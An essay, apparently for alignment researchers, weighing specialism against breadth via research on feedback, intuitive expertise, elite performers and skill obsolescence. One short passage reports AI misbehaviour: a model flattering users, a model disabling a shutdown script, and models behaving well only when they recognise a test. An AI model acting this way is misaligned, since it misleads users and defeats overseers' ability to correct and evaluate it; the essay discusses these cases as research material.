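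They also discuss the *hot stove effect*, in which people avoid whatever went badly before and so never find out whether the bad experience was typical. This is a risk for anyone who follows the Google DeepMind interpretability team's advice to check after about two weeks whether a new direction shows promise. A researcher who gives up a good method after two bad weeks never gets the evidence that would have changed their mind. A longer trial makes that mistake less likely, but wastes more time on methods that really are bad.

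Hogarth and colleagues say little about changing environments, though these matter most to someone choosing a specialism in alignment. They regard such environments as generally wicked, because what people learned no longer fully matches what they face. But a changing environment can be kind if people can learn the pattern of change, as they do with the seasons. A researcher who tests a method on models of four sizes can see whether it weakens as models grow, and make a reasonable guess about a slightly larger model. Experience with the models of 2023 was much less help in predicting which interpretability tools people would prefer in 2026.

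### Two conditions for trusting intuition

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein set out two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009). The environment must contain valid cues, or reliable signs of what is going on, and the expert must have had an opportunity to learn them. The business publication Commoncog quotes these conditions in its article *Ill-Structured Domains Aren't Necessarily Wicked*.

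Kahneman and Klein trusted a fire commander's sense that a building is about to collapse, or a nurse's sense that an infant is developing an infection, more than a trader's feeling about a share. Burning buildings and sick infants probably give early signs, but if public information could predict a share's performance, the price would already reflect it.

An environment can meet one condition but not the other. Hogarth's example is a hospital emergency room, where patients show valid signs of disease but doctors rarely see how the treatment turned out. Patients with minor problems go back to their own doctors, and seriously ill patients move to another ward. The hospital could help emergency doctors learn by reporting outcomes to them. Such reports would not help the trader, who already sees what happens to every share but has no reliable signs to learn.

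Alignment researchers see few results from their choices between agendas, and there may also be few reliable signs of which agendas are good. A researcher who debugs one training run each working day gets more than 200 lessons a year, while one who changes agenda every four years would get ten in a forty-year career, each affected by luck, colleagues and funding. So even if good agendas have recognisable signs, nobody has had much chance to learn what they are.

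### Which alignment tasks give good feedback

Debugging a training run is mostly a kind task. The researcher can often see within hours whether the model's error has fallen, and will meet similar bugs again. The main exception is a bug that leaves a believable result, because a researcher who never finds it learns nothing from it.

Trying to beat a benchmark is also a fairly kind learning environment, as long as the researcher only wants to improve the score. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) tested AI models on eight open-ended problems of this sort from AI research and development. Each model designed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate coding agent ran the experiments. The best human experts needed an estimated 2.3 times as much computing power as the best model, Opus 5.5, to reach the same scores (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37).

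Researchers can set up some alignment problems to give quick feedback. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that AI agents had reduced ten measurable failures, such as deception and sycophancy, in small models. Each agent proposed a method, trained the model for about 30 minutes, checked the result on safety benchmarks and tried again. The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

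It is harder to predict which idea will win before anyone runs the experiment. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, tested how well a trained AI system and 25 human experts could predict which of two competing ideas from conference papers did better. The system had learned from the results of 6,000 other pairs and could look up papers. It was right 64.4% of the time on ideas about language processing, well ahead of the experts, and 77% of the time on the full test. Leading models of the time without this training did no better than guessing. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) reports that much smaller models can also learn to make such predictions from results on public leaderboards.

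These studies suggest that descriptions of research ideas contain valid cues to how well the ideas will work, and that experts have not fully learned them. One likely reason is that few researchers ever make 6,000 predictions and check the answers. Researchers might improve if they recorded their predictions and checked them against results, though both studies used published work, which probably contains few ideas that failed completely.

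A benchmark can also give excellent feedback about the wrong thing. For example, researchers made sparse autoencoders reconstruct activations more accurately without knowing whether this made the autoencoders more useful.

Feedback is much worse on whether a method will work on stronger models. In *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, frmsaul (2026) gives this as an example of a question that is hard to turn into a score, unlike resistance to jailbreaks. Researchers can test methods only on existing models, and a stronger model may differ in a way that affects whether the method works, for instance by recognising when it is being tested. Testing on somewhat larger models helps. Anthropic tried its agents' methods on models up to 4.7 times larger, which is useful evidence about the next step up but weaker evidence about a model that reasons differently.

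Learning to choose an agenda is even harder, because the researcher has to judge which problems will matter as well as which methods will work. Results take years, and nobody finds out what would have happened on the agenda they turned down.

### Do experienced researchers agree on what is promising?

If experience taught people to recognise good projects, experienced researchers should often choose the same ones. Baig, Joren and Benton (*TASTE*, 2026) collected evidence on this while building a benchmark for AI models. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals for safety research. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety scored the proposals from 1 to 5. Four of them scored each proposal alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

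Before the discussions, researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better 53% of the time, barely more than chance. Afterwards, overall agreement was 49%, but confidence had become more informative. When a researcher felt strongly confident after a discussion, researchers who had taken no part in it agreed 68% of the time.

For the benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept pairs of proposals that a strongly confident researcher had scored at least two points apart, and limited how often any one proposal could appear. This left 92 pairs. They estimate that other experienced researchers would agree with the label 77% of the time. The best AI model, Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time. The others were close to chance, including Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the best models on general tests of AI agents. With only 92 pairs, each score could be off by about ten percentage points, so small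 differences between models mean little.

TASTE measures agreement between people, because nobody carried out the proposals to see which would succeed. Ten researchers could share a mistaken belief, just as a colleague trained by the typhoid physician would have agreed with his diagnoses. A model that matched every label could therefore still choose bad projects.

Poor feedback also isn't the only possible reason for the low agreement at the start. The researchers had about six minutes to assess each proposal alone and another four to discuss it. Baig and colleagues went through recordings of the discussions and sorted the causes of disagreement:

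| Cause | Share of disagreements |
|---|---|
| Different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would generalise | 23% |
| Different views on how much importance, tractability and novelty should count | 21% |
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% |
| One researcher did not know relevant earlier work | 9% |
| Confusing text, or doubt about how well the proposal answered its question | 11% |
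| Other reasons | 19% |

More time would probably have prevented much of the misreading. Better feedback could slowly make people's factual expectations more alike, but people cannot learn from an experiment how much novelty is worth. Wide reading would help people avoid missing earlier work. But Baig and colleagues recommend that future studies ask people to judge proposals within their narrower areas of expertise, because so much disagreement came from different factual expectations. They have not tested whether specialists would agree more.

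The comparison between people and models is also slightly uneven, because the models did not discuss the proposals with anyone. Fable 5 also reached 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, but did much worse on the other 18, apparently because it gave too much weight to how well each proposal answered the question.

Still, AI models did much better on Sherburn's problems, where a score showed whether an experiment had helped, than on TASTE. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, found a similar divide in political science, where the newest models designed better studies than those a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to choose better questions. Poor feedback on which questions are worth asking could explain both results, although the noise in TASTE's labels would limit any model's score.

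### Does a wicked environment favour generalists?

Hogarth's distinction helps predict when someone's intuition will be accurate, but he and his colleagues did not compare specialists with generalists. To conclude from poor feedback that researchers should be broad, Epstein also has to show that breadth improves the feedback or gives people experience that better matches what they will face.

Experience in more than one area would sometimes help researchers judge methods better. A researcher who has read only about successful SAE projects might become more cautious after seeing another method fail in their own work. Someone from a different area may notice that a team's favourite method has always had the best engineers.

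An emergency room doctor who never sees how patients do afterwards would not learn much more by rotating through six emergency rooms, but would by staying in one and telephoning patients a month later. Likewise, a researcher who tries six methods and judges them all on the same misleading benchmark will develop unreliable intuitions about all six, and will get less practice in each.

Poor feedback is a reason to doubt specialists on some subjects. A researcher who has spent ten years choosing interpretability projects may have become more confident in their choices without becoming much more accurate. The same researcher may be excellent at working out why a training run failed, because they have had thousands of chances to check their explanations. Colleagues could reasonably trust their diagnosis of a failed run but want more evidence before joining them on a new research agenda.

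Hogarth and colleagues recommend making the learning environment kinder, which both specialists and generalists can do. In earlier experiments by Hogarth and Soyer, people watched the outcomes of a random process one after another before answering questions about probabilities. Their answers were quite accurate, even on problems that people usually get wrong. Alignment researchers can create similar practice by training a model to have a hidden motive and asking colleagues to find it. The colleagues then learn whether they were right, but the practice is useful only if the artificial motives resemble those that might arise by accident.

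Researchers can make the feedback on their choice of agenda clearer, even though nobody can simulate that choice this way. Drawing on a list of questions in Hogarth's 2001 book, Commoncog advises people to decide in advance what would count as success, record each decision when they make it, and check later whether the decision itself influenced the result. Someone starting work on a new interpretability tool could write down that within six months it should beat a linear probe on two of three named tasks. If it doesn't, they have learned something about their own judgement years before the field agrees on how good the tool is.

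### Studying many cases of one problem

Commoncog also describes *Cognitive Flexibility Theory*, an account of expertise that recommends a different kind of breadth. The theory came out of work on training doctors faster and concerns *ill-structured domains*, where cases with the same name can differ greatly. Two heart attacks may look very different, for example, whereas the method for solving a quadratic equation is always the same.

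Learning the general principle saves a lot of time in a well-structured domain, but in an ill-structured one a principle that worked in one case may fail in the next. According to the theory, people should therefore study many varied cases in detail and compare a new problem with parts of several old ones.

Whether a domain is ill-structured is a separate question from whether its feedback is good, as these alignment examples show:

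| | Good feedback | Poor feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Well-structured | Fixing a calculation that makes the program crash | Writing a calculation whose result nobody checks |
| Ill-structured | Looking for a hidden motive that colleagues put into a model | Judging whether a model in public use has a hidden motive |

Misbehaviour by AI models looks ill-structured, because its causes differ from case to case. GPT-4o flattered its users, and its developer suspected that a reward based on user ratings contributed. Gemini 2.5 Pro disabled a shutdown script because its instructions conflicted. Another model may behave well only because it recognises a test. Explaining all of these cases with one rule about misaligned goals would get at least the Gemini case wrong. The statistics and linear algebra behind a researcher's tools are well-structured, so it makes sense to learn their principles.

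On this account, a researcher who specialises in detecting deception should look for variety within that problem, for example by using several methods to study fifty incidents, including false alarms, across models from several developers. Epstein would advise the same person to look for ideas in other areas. Both kinds of breadth take time, and a year spent studying fifty incidents leaves little for learning about AI governance.

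Cognitive Flexibility Theory comes from medicine, where a teacher can often say what was wrong with each patient. Alignment researchers don't always know what went wrong in a case, and someone who studies many misdiagnosed cases could become firmly convinced of the wrong lesson. Fifty varied incidents should prepare a researcher for the next model better than five similar ones, but because they all come from existing models, they cannot include a kind of deception that only a more capable model could carry out.

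## Whether trying several fields first leads to better performance

Variety may be most useful early in a career. A researcher could try several areas for a year or two before specialising in one. Most of the evidence on whether this works comes from a long debate about how young athletes, musicians and chess players should spend their time.

### Deliberate practice

The case for starting early and sticking to one thing owes much to the psychologist Anders Ericsson. In 1993 he and two colleagues proposed that people perform at different levels largely because they have done different amounts of *deliberate practice*, meaning activities designed specifically to improve performance. They asked violinists to estimate how much they had practised each week over the years. The best violinists had accumulated over 10,000 hours on average, the good ones less than 8,000, and the least accomplished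 group less than 5,000, according to *The Relationship Between Deliberate Practice and Performance in Sports* (Macnamara, Moreau and Hambrick, 2016). Malcolm Gladwell's *Outliers* then popularised the "10,000-hour rule", according to Scientific American's *Here's how much practice you need to become the best*.

If practice in one discipline matters this much, a person who starts late or divides their time will struggle to catch up. But the violin study could not show that practice caused the differences, because talented students may practise more.

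Later research found that practice explained less of the variation in performance than Ericsson had thought. In one study, chess players needed between 3,016 and 23,608 hours of deliberate practice to reach master level. In 2014, Macnamara and colleagues combined results from over 11,000 people and found that deliberate practice accounted for 26% of the variation in performance in games, 21% in music, 18% in sport, 4% in education and less than 1% in professions. Professions are the closest of these to alignment research, though performance at work is harder to measure than performance in a race.

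The 2016 study focused on sport and combined 34 studies of 2,765 athletes. Among those who competed at national level or above, practice accounted for only 1% of the variation in performance. Highly skilled athletes started their sport no earlier than less skilled ones.

Defenders of deliberate practice reply that such studies often mix it with less effective training. *Not All Practice Is Created Equal* supports them with data on 44,213 Chess.com players, who spent over 90% of their time playing games. Activities closer to deliberate practice were associated with 3.61 times as much improvement for the same effort. However, chess is a kind learning environment, where players can look up the best move afterwards. Researchers cannot check their choice of project in this way.

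### Athletes who tried other sports

The critics also had evidence that time spent on other disciplines might help. *What Makes a Champion?* (Güllich, Macnamara and Hambrick, 2021) combined 51 reports on 6,096 athletes, 772 of them world-class. Successful juniors and successful adults had nearly opposite histories.

| | Better juniors, compared with weaker juniors | World-class adults, compared with national-class adults |
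|---|---|---|
| Started their main sport | Earlier | Later |
| Practice in their main sport | More | Less |
| Practice in other sports | Less | More |
| Early progress | Faster | Slower |

Coach-led practice in other sports mattered, but games that young people organised themselves made little difference to performance at any age. The Association for Psychological Science's summary, also called *What Makes a Champion?*, gives Roger Federer, who played many sports before concentrating on tennis, as an example of the common pattern among world-class adults. Venus and Serena Williams, who started tennis at three, are exceptions.

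### The 2025 review in *Science*

In December 2025 the same three researchers and Michael Barth extended the argument beyond sport. *Recent discoveries on the acquisition of the highest levels of human performance* (Güllich, Barth and colleagues, 2025) combined data on 34,839 leading adult performers in science, classical music, chess and sport.

Their first finding was that top young performers and top adults are mostly different people. In sport, 82% of international-level juniors did not reach that level as adults, and 72% of international-level adults had not reached it as juniors. So 18% of the juniors and 28% of the adults belonged to both groups. As a share of everyone in either group, the overlap is

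1 ÷ (1/0.18 + 1/0.28 − 1) ≈ 0.12

This is why the review describes the two groups as nearly 90% different. It reports similar figures for chess players and for top students at school and university.

The second finding was that the very best adults had often been behind their closest rivals when young. Physicists and chemists who won a Nobel Prize had less impact early on than nominees who never won. In a comparison of only 24 chess players, those who ranked in the world's top three were 48 rating points better at their peak than those ranked fourth to tenth, but had been 62 points worse at age 14.

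Third, the best adults had more experience outside their main discipline. World-class athletes had practised two other sports over nine years, on average. German scientists who won a Nobel Prize had studied or worked in more disciplines than those who won only Germany's highest science award, and had taken longer to get their first professorship. Across sport, science and music, the difference in outside experience was between 0.39 and 0.58 standard deviations. A difference of 0.5 would mean that the average person in the top group had more outside experience than about 69% of the other group.

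The evidence on scientists is hard to apply to a choice between alignment methods, because their outside experience included other professions, music and crafts. Playing the violin is much further from physics than sparse autoencoders are from linear probes.

### Three possible explanations

Güllich and colleagues suggest three reasons breadth might help. The *search-and-match* hypothesis is that people who try several disciplines are more likely to find one that suits their talents and preferences. The *enhanced-learning-capital* hypothesis is that varied experience makes people better at learning, partly because they discover which ways of learning work for them. The *limited-risks* hypothesis is that people who don't commit fully to one discipline are less likely to burn out, injure themselves or get stuck in work they no longer enjoy.

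These explanations lead to different advice. If breadth helps only by improving the match, a researcher who loves the first area they try has no reason to try others. If breadth makes people better learners, the same researcher would benefit from working elsewhere for a while, even if they planned to come back. Güllich seems to think both are true. In *Is talented youth nurtured the wrong way?*, an account from his university, RPTU, he recommends supporting young people in two or three disciplines, which need not be related.

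The review does not show how much each explanation contributes, and critics soon questioned whether there was anything to explain.

### Why a sample of elites can mislead

Downey's *Jumping to Conclusions* points out that height and jumping ability are uncorrelated in the general population. Among competitive volleyball players they are negatively correlated, because a short player needs to jump well to get onto a team. Two things that both help people get into a group can look like alternatives among the people who got in. Statisticians call this *Berkson's paradox*, or *collider bias*. When the review came out, Marginal Revolution's *How to rise to the very top?* asked whether the review contained this mistake, noting that short players seem to do well in the NBA.

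The computer scientist Alex Dimakis made the same criticism in a post quoted on Bubbles, a site that collects blog posts. He also said the review neglected base rates, since ordinary young performers far outnumber outstanding ones. The researcher Michel Nivard, in a note quoted in Punditokraterne's *Selektions bias* (2025), argued that early and adult performance are positively related in the population as a whole. He called the negative relationship among elites "the mechanical consequence of selection".

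Imagine 10,000 young athletes, of whom 100 are early stars:

| Level reached as an adult | Early stars | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| World-class | 10 | 20 |
| National-class | 40 | 40 |
| Lower | 50 | 9,840 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 |

An early star has a 10% chance of becoming world-class, about 50 times anyone else's chance. But two thirds of the world-class adults were not early stars. Of the 120 people who were early stars or world-class adults, 8% were both.

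A study of elite adults leaves out the third row. Of the 50 early stars who remain, 20% are world-class, compared with 33% of the 60 other athletes. Early success looks like a disadvantage in such a study, even though early stars were far more likely to reach the top.

This could happen if academy places, good coaches and funding carried some early stars to national level without exceptional talent. Athletes who reached that level without such help would need more talent, which would also give them a better chance of going further.

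A commenter in a Hacker News discussion started by MontyCarloHall raised a reasonable objection to this criticism: Berkson's paradox usually involves selecting people on a combination of two traits, whereas the review compared adults by their adult performance. In the simplest case, where early and adult performance both follow a bell curve and have a straight-line relationship, selecting on adult performance alone would weaken a positive correlation without reversing it.

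The reversal in the table happens because early success helps people reach national level more than it helps them reach world level. Early stars are about 100 times as likely as others to become national-class, but only 50 times as likely to become world-class. So the negative correlation among elites could be real and still give a young athlete no reason to avoid early success.

*Studying the Best Can Mislead* examined the problem with simulations and with data that followed chess players and athletes over time. Selection alone could make a useful predictor look weak or harmful among elites. The size of this distortion depended on who remained in the sample and how narrowly the researchers defined elite performance.

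Güllich and colleagues anticipated some statistical objections. They discuss *restriction of range*, in which a correlation shrinks because everyone in the sample is similar, and *regression to the mean*, in which extreme scores tend to be less extreme the next time. They argue that neither would produce a negative relationship between early and adult performance among the best adults. That doesn't answer the critics, because collider bias can produce one.

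### Selection affects both sides of the argument

The same problem applies to practice. An athlete who reached national level with relatively little practice in their main sport probably had other advantages, such as talent, which could also help them win medals. World-class athletes might then have practised less than national-class ones even if more practice would have helped them all. If time spent on other sports reduces practice in the main one, breadth could look helpful for the same reason.

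Careful matching doesn't remove this problem. Güllich had earlier compared 83 athletes who won medals at the Olympics or world championships with 83 who competed at that level without winning one. Scientific American reports that he matched the groups on age, gender and sport, and that the results suggested specialising later might help. But everyone in both groups had already reached the top level of their sport.

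*Right-Tail Range Restriction* describes a version of this problem in the work of Ericsson and others, who concluded that cognitive ability plays no role in developing expertise because they found no strong link between the two among experts. Critics objected that studying only experts leaves out most of the variation in ability. The estimate that practice explains just 1% of the differences in performance among elite athletes may be too low for a similar reason, although Macnamara and colleagues defined "elite" broadly, from national competitors to Olympic champions.

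### Which findings survive

The small overlap between early and adult stars is still accurate as a description. It shows that people who are not outstanding at the start can still reach the top, and that most people at the top started that way. It doesn't show that early performance predicts success poorly. Güllich and colleagues themselves calculate that the odds of reaching international senior championships were 49 times as high for athletes who had reached junior ones as for all other athletes.

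Many world-class performers did have broad backgrounds, so a few years of other activities did not prevent them from succeeding, but it is unclear whether those years helped. Rutgers' *What Happens to Early Youth Sport Stars?* (2026), a guide for parents and coaches, similarly accepts that late developers are common among elite adults, but warns that a negative correlation among elites cannot show that early success or specialising does any harm.

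Some of the review's late developers were late only compared with other exceptional performers. The review names the chess player Viswanathan Anand as someone who seemed less remarkable in his early years, but a commenter on The Common Reader pointed out that Anand was playing for India's senior team at 15 and was national champion at 16.

A better study would start with a large group of beginners, record how they divided their time, and follow all of them, including those who gave up. Even then, children who play three sports may differ from those who play one in talent, health or family income. To rule that out, researchers would have to assign children at random to extra sports and wait a decade or more.

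### Choosing a subject later in Scotland

In *Discovering One's Talent* (2011), the economist Ofer Malamud compared how often graduates of English and Scottish universities went into occupations unrelated to their degrees. English students usually choose their subject before university, while Scottish students have traditionally taken several subjects for about two years before specialising. The comparison involves adults and does not depend on picking out elites.

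Malamud reasoned that if university mainly teaches field-specific skills, Scottish graduates should switch more than English graduates, because they have spent less time on their subject and have less to lose. But if trying several subjects also teaches students what suits them, Scottish graduates should choose better and have less reason to switch. He found that they switched less, which suggests that choosing better reduced switching more than having less to lose increased it.

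People who chose a field too early could recover. In a companion paper, *Breadth versus Depth* (2010), Malamud found that graduates who switched to unrelated occupations earned less at first, but their pay then grew faster and the difference disappeared after several years.

This is better evidence for search and match than anything in the *Science* review, because it includes ordinary graduates and most of them did not choose which country's system they grew up in. But the two countries differ in other ways, since Scottish honours degrees usually take a year longer and the graduates often entered different labour markets. Malamud measured whether people stayed in their field, so his results do not show that the Scots were better at their jobs.

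### What this means for a 25-year-old researcher

The evidence on children applies poorly to a 25-year-old choosing research projects. Someone with a mathematics degree and two years in software has already tried more than one discipline. They also need to earn a living, and spending nine years in other fields, to match an athlete's nine years of other sports, would take them to 34.

The review's case for breadth is about what distinguishes world-class performers from excellent ones, and an alignment researcher may also have a different goal. Below that level, according to the review, adults who had practised their own discipline more tended to perform better, and practice in other disciplines made a negligible difference. A researcher trying to get a first job is in a position closer to theirs than to a Nobel nominee's.

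Sports also last much longer than alignment methods. A swimmer who specialises at eight can be confident that swimming will still exist when she is 25, so none of these studies tests whether breadth protects people when their discipline declines.

The search-and-match explanation carries over best to adult researchers, since they also find out what suits them by trying it. Suppose a researcher's fit with different areas follows a bell curve, and they learn about their fit with each area in a three-month trial. They then choose the area whose trial went best. The table shows how many standard deviations above average their fit with the chosen area would be.

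| Areas tried | Time spent | If trials reveal fit perfectly | If trials have a correlation of 0.5 with fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 months | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 6 months | 0.56 | 0.28 |
| 3 | 9 months | 0.85 | 0.42 |
| 6 | 18 months | 1.27 | 0.63 |

Going from one area to three improves the expected fit twice as much as going from three to six, and takes less time. Making trials more accurate can help as much as running more of them. Three trials that reveal fit perfectly would lead to a better choice than six that reveal it poorly.

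A trial is probably more accurate if the researcher does the area's ordinary work, such as training models, finding bugs and writing up a disappointing result. After three months of that, they can judge whether they are good at the work and want to keep doing it, but they will know much less about whether anyone will still need it in five years.

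## How quickly technical skills lose value

A researcher who finds an area that suits them still has to ask how long the skills they build there will stay useful. Writers on careers and training often describe this with a *skill half-life*, the time in which half of a body of technical knowledge loses its use. The usual estimates are five years for skills in general and two and a half for technical ones, but the evidence for them is much weaker than their popularity suggests. If they were accurate, they would worry anyone about to spend three years on one alignment method.

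### The half-life formula

The idea comes from radioactive decay. If a body of knowledge has a half-life of h years and its owner learns nothing new, then after t years

share still useful = 2^(−t/h)

| Half-life | After 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 years | 76% | 44% | 25% | 6% |
| 5 years | 87% | 66% | 50% | 25% |
| 10 years | 93% | 81% | 71% | 50% |

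The formula assumes that skills lose a constant fraction of their remaining value each year, about 24%, 13% and 7% for the three half-lives. It therefore describes large collections of skills better than single ones. If a field has a hundred methods and each has a 13% chance of falling out of use in any year, about half will remain after five years. But a specialist who knows only one of them will have lost either all of that skill's value or none of it.

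### Three kinds of loss

Technical skills can lose value when people forget them, when their knowledge becomes outdated, or when demand falls for knowledge that is still correct. A researcher who trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) in 2024 and then spent two years on AI policy may have forgotten how to diagnose a failed run. The settings they remember may be wrong for newer software. Their understanding of how to balance reconstruction error against the number of active latents may still be accurate, but fewer teams now need it. Demand can also fall because AI tools take over a task.

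Practice prevents forgetting and reading corrects outdated knowledge, but neither restores demand for a method. A specialist who uses one method every day is unlikely to forget it but is vulnerable if demand for it falls. A generalist with six methods depends less on demand for any one of them, but is more likely to forget the ones they rarely practise.

Bet On It's *Forgetting* quotes research suggesting that people lose more skill the longer they go without practice, and lose cognitive skills faster than physical ones. Performance fell by 1.00 standard deviations on tasks that require accuracy and by 0.32 on tasks that require speed. If the same is true of research skills, someone returning to a neglected method may work quickly before their results are reliable again.

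Popular half-life figures usually mix these kinds of loss. *The enterprise guide to closing the skills gap*, a 2019 IBM report by LaPrade, Mertens and colleagues, defines the half-life as the time it takes for a skill's value to fall by half, or for half the associated knowledge to become irrelevant. Those times can be very different. If many more people learn to train SAEs, the skill may lose half its market value even though all of the knowledge is still relevant.

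### Early estimates for engineers

The economist Fritz Machlup usually gets credit for applying the idea of a half-life to knowledge, in *The Production and Distribution of Knowledge in the United States* (1962). The book mainly measured how much the country spent on producing and spreading knowledge, which Machlup put at about 29% of national output in 1958.

In 1969, Zelikoff came closer to measuring obsolescence by comparing engineering colleges' course catalogues from different decades to see which courses had disappeared and which were new. The comparison shows how quickly teaching changed, but it is weaker evidence about engineers' skills, because a college may drop a course after moving its contents into another one, and graduates keep learning at work.

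In 1971 Dalton and Thompson compared engineers' ages with managers' ratings of their performance. The ratings peaked for engineers in their thirties, then declined. Outdated knowledge could explain the decline, but so could promotion, since companies move many good engineers into management and the older engineers who remain may be weaker on average. Managers may also have given the newest projects to younger staff.

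In 1972 the psychologist Samuel Dubin defined the half-life of professional competence as the time after training at which new developments have left professionals roughly half as competent to meet the demands of their work as they were at graduation. His definition is widely used, but his figures for various professions were estimates, because nobody had tested the same people at graduation and again years later.

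Newspapers had already picked up the idea by 1971. *Working world's obsolescence*, an article from that year, gave a 1960 engineering graduate's knowledge a half-life of four to seven years and concluded that it would be obsolete after eight to 14 years. But eight to 14 years is only two half-lives, so a quarter of the knowledge should still be useful.

Sherwin Rosen's *Measuring the obsolescence of knowledge* (1975) listed several direct ways to study how quickly knowledge becomes obsolete, including testing people of different ages, studying particular innovations, and using citations to find the half-lives of publications. Testing people is the most relevant to a researcher's own skills, but it is slow and expensive because someone has to find the same people again after years without practice.

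### Where the five-year figure comes from

Many of the organisations that repeat the five-year figure sell training or give advice about it. In October 2025 Gallagher, an insurance broker and consultancy, put the half-life of skills at five years, falling to 2.5 in fields such as IT and data analysis. It credited the five-year figure to the 2011 book *A New Culture of Learning*, but cited a post by Adobe (2020) that advertised training software. The post called the figure "oft cited" and did not explain how it was derived.

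LaPrade and colleagues at IBM wrote that the half-life of professional skills had once been 10 to 15 years and was now five, or less for technical skills. Their only reference for this was the World Economic Forum post *Skill, re-skill and re-skill again* (2017), which states that skills lose about half their value every five years.

The origin of the 2.5-year figure is even less clear. In another IBM post, *Skills Transformation For The 2021 Workplace*, Malik attributes it to "research" without naming any. The consultancy BCG wrote in 2023 that skills last less than five years on average and half as long in some technical fields, also without a source. Malik's post describes a scheme from *Skills aren’t soft or hard — they’re durable or perishable*, an article in Chief Talent Officer, a magazine for training managers. The scheme calls skills perishable if their half-life is under 2.5 years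 and durable if it is over 7.5, so 2.5 years is only a boundary between categories. Kreiner (2006) also uses the number in *Combating Obsolence*, but for how long engineers stay up to date if they learn nothing new. For the half-life of engineering knowledge, Kreiner gave only an upper limit of ten years.

In RedThread Research's podcast episode *Debunking the Proposed Half-Life of a Skill*, Matthew Daniel argues that the popular figures for a skill's half-life, 2.5 to 5 years, rest on faulty logic. He adds in *Let's not obsess about disappearing skills* (2024) that nobody has updated the framework in 50 years.

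None of the texts from Gallagher, Adobe, IBM or BCG describes a measurement, and their references lead only to other texts that repeat the figure. Details can also change as people repeat them. In 2017 the World Economic Forum's post predicted that 35% of the skills workers needed would have changed by 2020, but Adobe's post gives the same percentage as a change that had already happened.

The claim that half-lives are getting steadily shorter has similar problems. The 1971 newspaper article gave engineers four to seven years. *Taking the half-life of knowledge seriously* (McGee's Musings, 2019) quoted James Plummer, a dean of engineering at Stanford, who had put the half-life of engineering knowledge at three to five years. Plummer said he used to tell students that what they learned would be obsolete by graduation, so they should have a good time. By his figures, 40% to 57% of what they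 learned would still be useful four years later.

The newest numbers come from surveys and forecasts. Gallagher cites a January 2025 World Economic Forum forecast that 39% of workers' existing skills will be transformed or outdated within five years. Even if all of those skills became useless, the half-life of workers' skills would be about seven years. The Interview Guys' *Skills Now Expire Faster Than Companies Can Train You* reports a 2026 survey of more than 800 human resources leaders, in which 53% said critical skills in their industry become obsolete within three years. This shows that employers are worried, but they may not all mean the same thing by "obsolete".

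### What job advertisements show

The best evidence on how technical work changes comes from *Earnings Dynamics, Changing Job Skills, and STEM Careers* (Deming and Noray, 2020). The two Harvard economists compared 22.7 million online job advertisements from 2007 and 2019, about 80% of them from 2019. Each advertisement listed nine skills on average, from problem-solving to particular programming languages, and the data contained 15,003 different skills.

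They called a skill new if at least 1,000 job advertisements listed it in 2019 and it was either absent in 2007 or had become 20 times more frequent since. They called a skill old if at least 1,000 advertisements listed it in 2007 and it had since disappeared or become only a fifth as frequent. They also compared the same kind of job at the same employer in the same city, so that they would not mistake a change in which companies advertised online for a change in the work.

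In 2019, 47% of advertisements for computer and mathematical jobs asked for at least one new skill, compared with 29% for all jobs and under 20% in fields such as teaching and law. About a third of the overall change came from specific software, including rising demand for Python and R and falling demand for Adobe Flash.

Far fewer skills disappeared. Only about 16% of the computer and mathematical job advertisements from 2007 listed a skill that was obsolete by 2019. If technical skills had a half-life of five years, only 19% of the skills employers wanted in 2007 would still have been useful twelve years later, so nearly every advertisement should have listed something obsolete. The comparison is rough, because Deming and Noray defined obsolete strictly and a skill can change a lot while keeping its name. For example, someone who met a requirement for "machine learning" in 2007 would have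 had to learn deep learning to meet many such requirements in 2019. Still, the advertisements suggest that technical workers need to add new skills much more often than they have to abandon old ones.

To compare whole occupations, Deming and Noray calculated

skill change = sum over all skills of |share of advertisements in 2019 − share in 2007|

Suppose an occupation has three skills. Demand for Python rises from 10% of advertisements to 40%, demand for an older language falls from 30% to 5%, and demand for teamwork stays at 50%. The score adds the sizes of these changes, so it is 0.30 + 0.25 + 0, or 0.55. Across thousands of real skills, computer occupations scored 4.80 and school teachers 1.64, against an average of 3.01. The score measures how fast a job changes, but it cannot be converted into a half-life because it counts new skills as well as lost ones.

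Employers asked for new skills in about 41% of computing and engineering advertisements, whether the job required no experience or at least 12 years of it. In other occupations, the share fell from 29% for entry-level jobs to 24% for jobs that required four or more years. Alignment researchers will probably have to keep learning new tools after they become senior, unless they move into a role that doesn't use them.

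### How the earnings advantage shrinks

Deming and Noray explain pay in fast-changing jobs as a race between learning and obsolescence. In a simplified version of their model, a worker's earnings in year t are

w × (H + (t − 1) × a) × (1 − Δ)^(t − 1)

Here w is the career's basic rate of pay, H is the skill a worker brings from university, a is how much they learn each year, and Δ is the share of tasks that are new each year. The last term is another form of the half-life formula, so a Δ of 13% gives a half-life of five years.

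A worker who starts with 10 units of skill and learns 2 more each year would have 20 after five years if the job stayed the same. If Δ is 13%, half of the original tasks have gone by then, and the worker is back to the equivalent of 10. If Δ is 7%, they have the equivalent of about 14. With the same amount of learning, the worker gets a pay rise in the slower-changing job but not in the faster-changing one. This example exaggerates the loss because it ignores what people earn from new tasks. *STEM Careers and the Changing Skill Requirements of Work* (Deming and Noray, 2018), an earlier version of the study, included those earnings and still predicted slower wage growth in faster-changing careers.

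They tested the prediction on US census surveys of graduates aged 23 to 50. The size of the decline depends on who is in the comparison:

| Group | Earnings advantage early on | Later advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Male computing and engineering graduates, compared with men who had non-technical degrees (2018 version) | 39% at age 23–24 | 26% by 30, 17.5% by 40 |
| All computing and engineering graduates, compared with a mixed group that included education graduates (2020 version) | About 45% | 33% by 50 |
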